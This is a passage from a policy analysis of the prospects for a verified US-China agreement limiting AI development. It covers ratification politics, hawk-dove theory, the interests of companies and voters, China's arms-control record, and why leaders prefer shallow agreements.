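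Kimmel thinks these points are fair but still favours talks, starting where the two countries' interests align. In the inspection example, a senator who accepted the hawks' case would probably raise the minimum above 5.

Kimmel also asked two groups to rate 12 possible topics for a dialogue on AI safety: seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues. The former officials rated only two topics as more than 50 per cent feasible: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The groups are tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so the exact ratings mean little, but the former officials were more pessimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term.

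### A ban without China

Some members of Congress want to restrict AI without waiting for an agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Trump would probably veto either ban, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

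Even so, the bill could affect the talks by changing what companies would face without a deal. At present, a company that dislikes an agreement with China can expect to carry on as before if the agreement fails. If it expected a ban at home instead, it might prefer a treaty that also restrained its Chinese competitors, and the American win-set would grow.

The effect on Beijing could be the opposite. If Chinese negotiators thought Congress was about to restrain American companies anyway, they would have less reason to offer anything in return.

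### The president and the Pentagon

In Putnam's basic model, the negotiator has no personal views and only wants a deal that people at home will accept. Trump, however, wants to keep the American lead in AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September, according to ABC News.

Trump wrote that he himself wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and he did not blame the Senate. Congress can't negotiate with China in his place. The Senate votes only on treaties that a president submits, and the president can decline to ratify a treaty even after the Senate approves it. A Senate more open to a limit would therefore change little while Trump opposed one.

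The armed forces have their own reasons to object to an agreement. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. The Pentagon aims to have the command start work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November. After that, many officers' budgets and careers will depend on the weapons that an agreement might restrict. The services might then have to give up weapons they already had, whereas a limit signed earlier would mostly affect plans.

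*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) treats the backing of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, as necessary but not always sufficient for an arms treaty. A president can make that backing more likely by appointing chiefs who share his views. But senators often take their cue from the military, and a chief who sounded reluctant at a hearing could turn some of them against the treaty.

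### What the companies want

Chipmakers would gain from better relations with China but lose from a limit on the computing power used in training runs. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has long lobbied to sell more of them to Chinese customers. A limit on computing power would reduce demand for its main product in both countries. Nvidia has also objected to proposals to build shut-off switches into chips, and some ideas for enforcing limits on AI depend on such controls.

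The public only partly supports chipmakers. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, only 34 per cent of respondents favour broad cuts in trade with China, down from 57 per cent in 2021, but supporters of both parties largely agree on restricting technology exports. Similarly, respondents to a survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank, preferred closer economic cooperation with China to further separation by 66 per cent to 12, but most were wary of sharing technology.

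The companies that build the largest models have more reason to want a limit, if it also binds their rivals. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, ABC News reported. He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's work that month and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

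Amodei's warning is in effect an argument for a verified limit. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to rivals, and a treaty that bound Chinese laboratories would reduce this risk. The companies may have had other motives, since strict rules can protect large firms from smaller competitors. Either way, their statements make it harder for senators to dismiss limits on AI as a threat to American industry.

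But the statements did not settle how much access the companies would give inspectors. Their most valuable secrets include their training methods and finished models, and they especially do not want an inspector from a rival government near either. A company that calls for a slowdown may therefore be the same one that would set the 6 in the inspection example. In September, OpenAI proposed that governments set up secure channels for sharing information about security threats. This was easier for it to support than inspections, because sharing information need not let anyone into its laboratories.

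The executives can make their case directly to the president. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both attended the state dinner for Xi at the White House.

### What voters say

Polls from 2026 suggest that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but that fewer would accept losing the lead to China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. Answers were harsher about the most powerful systems, and more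 than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

Pollsters got less consistent answers when they asked people to choose between safety and keeping the American lead in AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether to accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind, and Trump's voters especially valued staying ahead. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

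The wording may explain much of the difference, since "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down and falling behind. Change Research also works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups. More importantly, both questions describe the United States restraining itself while China carries on. Someone who rejected one-sided restraint could still support a limit on both countries, particularly if inspectors could check compliance.

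Many Americans don't think their country has a lead in AI to lose. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in June which country was more advanced in AI, three times as many named China as the United States, and many others were unsure.

Americans also show some goodwill towards diplomacy in general. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports broad support for more cooperation with Beijing on diplomatic issues. The Committee of 100, a civic group, carried out the survey in June 2025. The survey was not about AI, and people who support cooperation may still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

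Voters may never form a firm view on inspections. Just before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found majority support for the treaty, but Kreps and colleagues note that 83 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. AI gets far more public attention than nuclear treaties did in 2010, but the rules for inspecting data centres probably won't get much of it. Public support can make it politically safer for a senator to back a limit, but senators with defence expertise will probably have more say than voters over its terms.

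### Whether it takes a hawk

Political scientists have long suspected that hawks, who favour confrontation, can sell a peace deal at home more easily than doves, who favour compromise. The usual example is Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who visited China in 1972. The Democratic senator Mike Mansfield said beforehand that "perhaps only a Nixon" could have got away with it. The Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China* calls this a myth, because other American politicians had argued for engagement and China had invited some of them first. But an invitation from Beijing doesn't show how American voters would have reacted if Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat Nixon beat in 1968, had made the same trip as president.

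Kreps and colleagues explain the hawk's advantage with a mathematical model of treaty approval. Each politician judges military spending by the formula

U = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that the politician's own country spends on its armed forces and f is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of some international prize, such as influence, multiplied by g, the value that the politician puts on it. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

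Suppose that both countries spend 25 per cent and a treaty would cut this to 15 per cent. Give the hawk a g of 1.44 and the dove a g of 0.64. The formula then produces these scores:

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

The president knows more than most senators about whether the rival will comply with the treaty. A hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so senators can infer from a hawk's signature that compliance is likely. They learn nothing about compliance from a dove's signature, because a dove values the savings more than the lost influence and so gains even if the rival does not comply.

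A dovish president can still win ratification by persuading a hawkish senator with inside knowledge to endorse the treaty. In exchange, the president usually agrees to more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover, a concession that Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. The endorsement can convince other senators even if they know about the deal, provided the endorser is hawkish enough.

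The researchers compared two pairs of treaties to see whether dovish presidents had to concede more to win approval. Nixon and George W. Bush won approval for theirs easily. Obama had to promise a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to win approval for New START. Carter came close to a similar bargain over SALT II, but a series of crises made the Soviet Union look less trustworthy and made the concessions he needed to offer too great. Four treaties is a small sample, and they were not equally demanding. Bush's treaty, for instance, had no inspection rules of its own.

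To win hawkish votes for an AI treaty, a president might well offer more money for military AI. For example, a president could promise to expand the Autonomous Warfare Command in return for votes for a ceiling on training runs. The added funding would then speed up military AI even as the treaty limited training.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Mattes and Weeks tested the hawk's advantage on the public. They describe the main experiment in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). In April and May 2017, 1,200 American adults read about an imaginary president in 2027 who was in a dispute with China over the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Republican or a Democrat. Half the adults read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he had kept existing policy.

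Making the concession raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawk by 12, so the hawk's advantage was about 23 points. Participants then learned how China had responded. If China took advantage, both presidents lost approval, but the dove lost much more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval, while the dove still lost some.

The experiment involved China and is nearly current, but its results may not carry over to AI. The president in the experiment made a one-sided concession, whereas a verified limit on AI would bind both countries. Voters are also cautious about withdrawing troops, but most already want to slow down on AI, so a dovish president might have much less to explain.

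Trump also differs from the imaginary hawkish president in the experiment. Participants knew little about that president, whereas Americans have had a decade to form opinions of Trump, and 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI in the October 2026 poll. Trump could also lose support if Americans see China's leader as a hawk. In a follow-up study of 1,455 people in 2019, participants were more critical of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they expected the other country to cheat.

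A hawk also has to want the deal. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that hawks have more credibility at home but less motivation to seek peace. Credibility matters more in a democracy because voters can punish the leader, so a dove has more freedom to act in an autocracy. The best pairing is therefore a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, such as Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, or Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Both pairs made peace, so these examples don't show how often such pairings fail. Xi speaks more warmly of AI safeguards than Trump does, but it is uncertain whether he would act as a dove once inspections came up.

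Trump could probably get an AI treaty through the Senate more easily than a Democratic president could. Republican senators would find it harder to call him weak on China, and many Democrats already favour restraint. For now, the main obstacle on the American side is that he has shown little interest in a binding limit.

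## What China's leaders want from the talks and what they refuse

China's leaders can get much of what they want from AI talks without accepting a limit on AI. The talks let them meet the Americans as equals, which they value in itself, and object to US chip restrictions. A binding limit with inspections would interfere with their plans to catch up with the United States and modernise their armed forces, both of which they prefer to pursue without outside scrutiny.

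### What Beijing gains by talking

At the three-way summit with Trump and Putin in November 2026, Xi said that major countries "shoulder special responsibilities", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). A two-country dialogue supports China's claim to be one of those countries. Fudan University read Bessent's remarks about "two AI superpowers" as the first public American admission that China was a peer. That is a generous reading, since Bessent also said the Chinese were "substantially behind us". But Beijing gains some of this recognition just by meeting, whatever the two sides discuss.

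Beijing also wants relief from export controls. Fudan University calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity about the AI dialogue, though this mostly tests the United States, which issues the licences.

China complains about US export controls on chips, but Chinese interests are divided. By May 2026, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The US government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Chinese-made AI chips made up 41 per cent of domestic shipments in 2025. Companies that train models want the best chips they can get, but Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative, would lose sales if the controls were lifted.

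The Party feared losing control over AI before the talks began. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites subversion. The State Council Information Office's latest arms control policy paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), applies a similar concern to weapons and calls for human control over them "to prevent unauthorized actions". The PLA answers to the Party rather than to the state, and the paper describes a highly centralised nuclear command under the Central Military Commission. For leaders who value such tight control, a weapon that picks its own targets poses much the same problem as an officer who ignores orders. This makes China's calls for human control more credible than most diplomatic statements, but it gives Beijing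 no reason to let outsiders verify that its own weapons are under human control.

Both governments worry about criminals and terrorists using powerful models, because both countries' banks and power grids are vulnerable to the same attacks. But cooperating against this threat could have a drawback for China, whose companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a model after that, so a serious effort to keep powerful models away from non-state actors might require those companies to stop publishing them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May 2026 that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

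### Why the leadership resists limits

China's leaders think they can still catch up. In May 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, put China eight months behind the United States in AI (*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). Fudan University prefers a public ranking of models, on which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March. On either measure, the gap looks small enough that Beijing would be reluctant to sign anything that stopped China from closing it.

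The PLA has its own plans for AI. It describes its modernisation in overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplied tanks, ships and aircraft, "informatisation" linked them through sensors and networks, and the next stage, "intelligentisation" (*zhinenghua*), adds AI that can coordinate drone swarms, sort intelligence and advise commanders. At the Party congress in 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and software that advises commanders might make up for some of their inexperience.

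The 2025 white paper says China will not take part in an AI arms race, but the same sentence commits China to advancing "military intelligence", which here means using AI in its armed forces. The paper calls on major countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, but its section on the subject proposes no limits on capabilities and no way to inspect them.

Chinese diplomats have also been careful in defining which autonomous weapons states should ban. Their 2022 working paper for UN talks describes a weapon that is lethal, acts without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that go beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to count, the ban would not cover a drone that can be shut off after launch.

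China's habit of secrecy comes from decades of being the weaker side. In *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), Wu Riqiang, a security scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, argues that the usual theory of arms control grew out of relations between two roughly equal superpowers, and that China developed a different tradition. He describes its priorities as protecting military modernisation, building capability before offering reassurance, and staying highly secretive. A country with a small arsenal has good reason to be secretive. If a rival learns how many missiles it has and where they are, the rival may be tempted to destroy them all in a first strike, and uncertainty about the arsenal deters such an attack.

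Disclosing computing power would pose a similar problem, because Washington could learn from a full list of the chips in Chinese data centres which of its export controls had gaps.

Chinese strategists also suspect that arms control keeps the weaker side weak. Wu writes in an earlier article, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, that one purpose of negotiating is to limit the opponent's forces while steering competition towards areas where one's own side has the advantage.

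A Chinese official who has read the history of the US-Soviet strategic arms talks might well wonder whether an American request to inspect data centres was meant to be accepted. Early in those talks, the US National Security Council drew up four options. Henry Kissinger favoured the second, but advised Nixon to propose the third or fourth first, to satisfy Americans who wanted disarmament. Kissinger added a demand for on-site inspections because he knew the Soviets would refuse it. They did, and the two sides settled on the second option.

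### The nuclear record

China's nuclear diplomacy is the best available guide to how it might treat limits on AI. In April 2019, Trump proposed three-way nuclear arms control to Vice-Premier Liu He, who was at the White House for trade negotiations. China refused, and has refused every such request since, arguing that the two largest arsenals must shrink first.

China's much smaller arsenal helps explain its refusal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 nuclear warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026) ("China rejected a proposal to take part in trilateral nuclear disarmament"). A freeze or equal percentage cuts would leave the United States with about eight times as many warheads as China. In February 2026, foreign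 ministry spokesman Lin Jian said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026).

That objection explains why China would reject a freeze, but not why it has also avoided talks that would impose no limits. Officials from the two countries met once, in November 2023, and a senior American complained afterwards of having learned nothing new. On 17 July 2024, Lin announced that China would hold off on another round, citing US arms sales to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). The Chinese government said that Washington bore full responsibility (Xinhua, *China*, 2024).

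In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) says he thinks Taiwan was only part of the reason for the suspension. Lin also said the wider political atmosphere was seriously compromised, at a time when Washington was restricting trade and technology and increasing its military activity near China. Four months before the announcement, American and Chinese nuclear experts had met unofficially in Shanghai. One Chinese participant told Kulacki's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, that after many years they had "lost heart" in the process. Officials summarised the experts' opinions for senior leaders, and Kulacki thinks those opinions very likely influenced the decision.

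China suspended the talks to punish the United States for unrelated behaviour. It could also suspend the AI dialogue after the next large arms sale to Taiwan.

In November 2024, four months after China suspended the nuclear talks, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China has long accepted promises of this kind. It has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 1998 it declared jointly with the United States that neither would target its nuclear weapons at the other. These promises concern how a state would use its weapons, so they don't require it to cut its arsenal or disclose how many weapons it has or where they are. The 2025 white paper, China's first on arms control in twenty years, makes this preference official policy. It states that on nuclear matters "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance"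 and that each country should decide for itself what to disclose.

China's position may have softened slightly since then. On 15 October 2026, its embassy in Washington said that arms control consultations were possible if the United States respected China's key interests, according to Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* ("Chinese embassy in the US: open to discussing arms control, but the US must create the conditions", 2026). But at about the same time, another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, again rejected joining disarmament negotiations. The two statements are compatible because a government can consult without negotiating reductions.

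*China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that Xi did not repeat the demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first when he agreed to the three-way nuclear dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. China has not confirmed this. Such a cut would still leave the American arsenal about five times the size of China's, so if the offer was real, Beijing may want a visible American sacrifice more than equality.

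### Inspections that China accepts

China does let foreign inspectors in under some treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. The government says in the white paper that no other member has received more. The inspectors work for an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and visit plants that China has declared.

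China has accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than 25 years, even though chemical plants, like data centres, have commercial secrets. This is the best evidence that Chinese secrecy has limits. But a US-China deal on AI would probably involve very different terms. The convention binds nearly every country by the same rules and sends inspectors from a neutral organisation. China also benefits from it, because it obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its troops abandoned there during the Second World War. And chemical weapons matter little to the PLA's plans, whereas AI is central to them.

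The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site. No member has ever demanded one, so China has never had to decide whether to admit inspectors to a site it had not declared.

China takes a similar position on other treaties. It hosts monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty and has joined exercises for on-site inspections, but, like the United States, it has signed the treaty without ratifying it. It favours adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, an effort that Washington abandoned in 2001. In the white paper, it asks the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to make cuts that are "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding". Beijing therefore accepts verification in principle but objects to revealing its most important military programmes to the United States while China is behind.

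### The preference for the United Nations

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, when asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough. He also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

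The UN suits Beijing for practical reasons. Developing countries form a majority there, and many share China's dislike of technology restrictions. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the General Assembly on helping poorer states build AI capacity. In one paragraph of the white paper, China calls for both international rules on military AI and the removal of "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". At the UN, it can thus present its complaint about chip restrictions as a matter of fairness to developing countries. Broad consensus also takes a long time to reach, which suits China because it wants time to catch up.

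China has also proposed an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would likely have its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan at a conference there in July 2025 and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit that autumn. The organisation's stated purpose is to share the benefits of AI and coordinate rules, and Beijing did not propose that it carry out inspections.

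These efforts are in tension with China's wish to be America's equal, because a private arrangement between two AI powers is the kind of exclusive club that Li warned about. So far, Beijing has handled this by presenting the US dialogue as a contribution to wider governance. A verified limit that only Washington and Beijing had written would be harder to present that way.

### The argument that Beijing sees arms control as a struggle

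McGuire makes the case against trusting these talks from experience, having led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. It runs roughly as follows:

1. China's main worry about AI is falling further behind the United States, so the danger of terrorists misusing it comes second.
2. Beijing uses safety talks to seek the technology it needs to catch up, as its complaints about chips in Geneva showed.
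3. Leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington helped to bring down the Soviet Union.
4. China would see any limit on its AI as arms control of this kind.
5. Its leaders never lived through a Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first agreements.
6. China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, and nobody could verify one on AI.

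McGuire concludes that no effective agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. To change that, McGuire proposes restricting the dialogue to safety and tightening export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months.

The record supports the first two premises fairly well. The third is plausible, but the word "struggle" is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because party officials use the Chinese term, *douzheng*, for everything from diplomacy to fighting corruption. Wu treats arms control as a contest but still concludes that the Cold War agreements broadly kept the world stable and that China may have to join some form of arms control. The Kissinger episode suggests that American officials sometimes saw arms control as a contest too.

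Chinese leaders have a nuclear crisis to remember. In 1969, after border clashes, Moscow hinted at a nuclear strike, and Mao dispersed the leadership from Beijing. But China was far weaker than the Soviet Union, and Chinese leaders were more likely to learn from this to hide and strengthen their deterrent than to negotiate.

The claim that China does not keep its agreements is too sweeping. Critics usually cite the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, agrees that Beijing's record on such bilateral deals calls for vigilance, though it favours talks. But China has also undergone hundreds of chemical inspections. It seems to have complied better with a treaty that has inspectors than with a promise that had none, which is an argument for verification.

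The remedy is the weakest part of McGuire's argument. China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States for sixty years, and that never led it to accept limits. McGuire could reply that a small nuclear arsenal still deters an attack, while second-best AI might not. That may be true, but Chinese leaders who feared American AI that much would also have more reason to hide their own.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that China wants to overturn the present international order, so it cannot share the American aim of stability, and neither pressure nor skilful diplomacy will change that. The weakness of this argument is that rivals with opposed goals can still fear the same accident.

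### Chinese experts on shared danger

Several Chinese experts made that point when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country could mistake a malfunction in another's AI for a deliberate attack. Xiao thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested joint exercises, shared definitions and a way to communicate about incidents. The September channel is meant to provide that communication.

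Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the human-control pledge to Britain, France and Russia, and to work out in detail how to assess the risks. Sun considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, but hoped the two countries could agree on red lines. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States had the means to lead the world towards a solution.

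These writers' views suggest that some people in Beijing take the danger seriously. But in the views collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, none of them asked for a ceiling on AI or for inspections. Cai wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and report safety incidents to each other, but said China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. American officials who want inspections would probably have to let China help write the rules.

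The experts published their articles just before or during a summit at which their government wanted a dialogue, and the official newspaper People's Daily was making similar points. The articles are therefore evidence of what the Party was content for people to read in May 2026, but only indirect evidence of what Xi believes.

### Approval without a vote

An American treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, and Xi faces no comparable obstacle. In Wu's terms, though, an agreement would have to overcome a tradition that puts modernisation and secrecy first, and the officials who uphold that tradition would have to carry out the agreement.

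If Xi agreed to let inspectors visit large data centres, officials could limit or delay the visits while claiming to follow his instructions. The industry ministry would have to define "large", and could set the threshold so high that few sites qualified. Security officials would decide which rooms contained state secrets. The commerce ministry might delay the first visit until Washington cut a tariff, and the PLA could insist that its own sites were exempt.

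Chinese treaty obligations already require this kind of coordination. More than seven ministries and institutions share the work of implementing the Biological Weapons Convention, and a joint meeting of ministries oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. These arrangements show that Beijing can make its bureaucracy cooperate when the leadership cares enough, though it has had decades of experience with these treaties.

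Chinese companies have less power than American ones to resist openly, since they cannot realistically sue the government or campaign against a treaty. They could still delay, or leave machines off a list. McGuire reports that Chinese developers have used smuggled American chips and rented others through the cloud. An inspector counting the chips in a data centre might find smuggled ones, so the company and the officials who had overlooked them would both want to keep the inspector out.

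Outsiders can see very little of the debate inside China's government. Chinese generals do not testify at public hearings, and newspapers do not report which ministry lost an argument. In October 2025, the Party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission and the commander of the country's missile forces. Foreign analysts cannot tell whether the purge left Xi freer to overrule the military or made the remaining officers afraid to suggest any compromise with the United States.

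Observers are left to study wording. Xi's November statement, for example, left out the sentence about American and Russian cuts. The omission could mean that policy has changed, or only that Xi, as host of the summit, did not want to embarrass two guests.

This secrecy also weakens Chinese negotiators because they can't prove what their own side would reject. An American who says that the Senate would reject a proposal can point to speeches and past votes. A Chinese official who says that the PLA would never accept inspections has no such public record to cite, even if the claim is true.

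## Why leaders prefer agreements that are easy to announce

A headline agreement is one that leaders value mainly because they can announce it, whatever it changes in practice. If neither state would do anything differently because of an agreement, the announcement is its only effect. This is a better test than the agreement's size, because small agreements can still be useful.

The May 1972 Moscow summit between President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev produced both a practical agreement and a declaration of principles. The Incidents at Sea agreement, which naval officials negotiated almost entirely by themselves, required captains to stop mock attacks on each other's ships. The Basic Principles of US-Soviet Relations called for restraint and calm in crises. According to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a once-secret history by State Department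 historians, Moscow cared a great deal about the Basic Principles because they implied that the two countries were equals. Yet it is hard to name a decision that they changed. Seventeen months after the summit, during a war in the Middle East, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to deter the Soviets from intervening.

### How much an agreement asks of a state

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The paper was a response to scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties with little threat of punishment. The Chayeses concluded that violations come mainly from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that governments should talk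 such problems through instead of punishing each other.

Downs and colleagues argue that governments may keep their treaties because they choose to sign ones that require little of them. They illustrate this with a school board member who dislikes spending on music and counts the mistakes at school orchestra concerts. Orchestras that have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

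The researchers support this with a model of two countries cutting tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. In their example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Those figures come from assumptions about trade, but the logic carries over to AI once we add the chance of getting caught. Roughly speaking, a state will keep an agreement if

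G < p × L

where G is what it would gain by cheating, p is the chance that its rival notices, and L is what the rival's punishment would cost it. If nobody can check compliance, p is close to zero. The only agreements likely to survive are then those that a state gains almost nothing by breaking.

An agreement's depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing a treaty's terms with the situation at signing or with the trend before it, but admit that both methods are crude. They consider SALT II, the 1979 strategic missile treaty, shallow because it would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent.

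The researchers have more trouble explaining the treaties signed between 1987 and 1991. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, yet neither set out punishments for cheating. The researchers suggest that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That could be right, but a theory that explains away deep treaties in this way is hard to disprove. Both treaties also had extensive inspections, so they do not show that states can make deep cuts without checks.

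Defenders of shallow agreements say that such agreements build habits and institutions that later support deeper ones. Two cases in the same article support this view. Under the world's main trade agreement, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling until members created the World Trade Organization in 1995 and removed the veto. Tanker operators ignored limits on dumping oil at sea from 1954 until 1978, when governments began requiring separate ballast tanks instead. Compliance then became almost perfect, as port inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000.

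In both cases governments already had a text to amend and a forum to amend it in, which probably helped. But the improvement came with stronger enforcement, which took 24 years for tankers and nearly 50 for trade.

### Why the checks might go first

Leaders have a reason to avoid verification. They get credit for an agreement on the day they sign it, but verification causes political trouble both before that, when officials argue over access, and afterward, when inspectors arrive. A summit also creates a deadline for having something to sign, and voters cannot easily tell a deep agreement from a shallow one. A leader who is running out of time will therefore drop the checks, because they take the most work and earn the least public credit.

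The best-documented test of this argument is SALT I, the two agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the Moscow summit as a result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences indefinitely.

Nixon cared about getting credit for arms control. In secret recordings from 1971, studied by Garrity and Mahan in *Nixon and Arms Control*, he worried that the State Department and his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, would get the praise. He often mentioned how much John F. Kennedy had gained politically from the 1963 nuclear test ban, though he thought little of its strategic value. That May he announced on television that the US and Soviet governments would work towards an agreement. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) recounts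 that a year later, shortly before the Moscow summit, he told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. At the summit, he and Brezhnev arranged one signing a day to maximise publicity.

Negotiating can also bring leaders blame instead of credit. Gerald Ford met Brezhnev in Helsinki in 1975, and the hostile public reaction weakened him politically. Leaders disagree about what voters will reward. Trump played down AI guardrails less than six weeks before the 2026 midterms, although polls suggested that most Americans wanted AI to slow down. He apparently saw more to gain from defending the American lead.

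The evidence on how much verification burdens leaders is mixed. A complete ban on missile defences would have been the easiest to verify, because any test would have violated it. But Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing, so negotiators had to define which tests and radars the ABM Treaty allowed. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, those officials accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that they could keep testing. They weakened verification to preserve a military option, and publicity had little to do with it. Verification can also win votes in the Senate, so a president gains most from dropping it when the agreement doesn't need a Senate vote.

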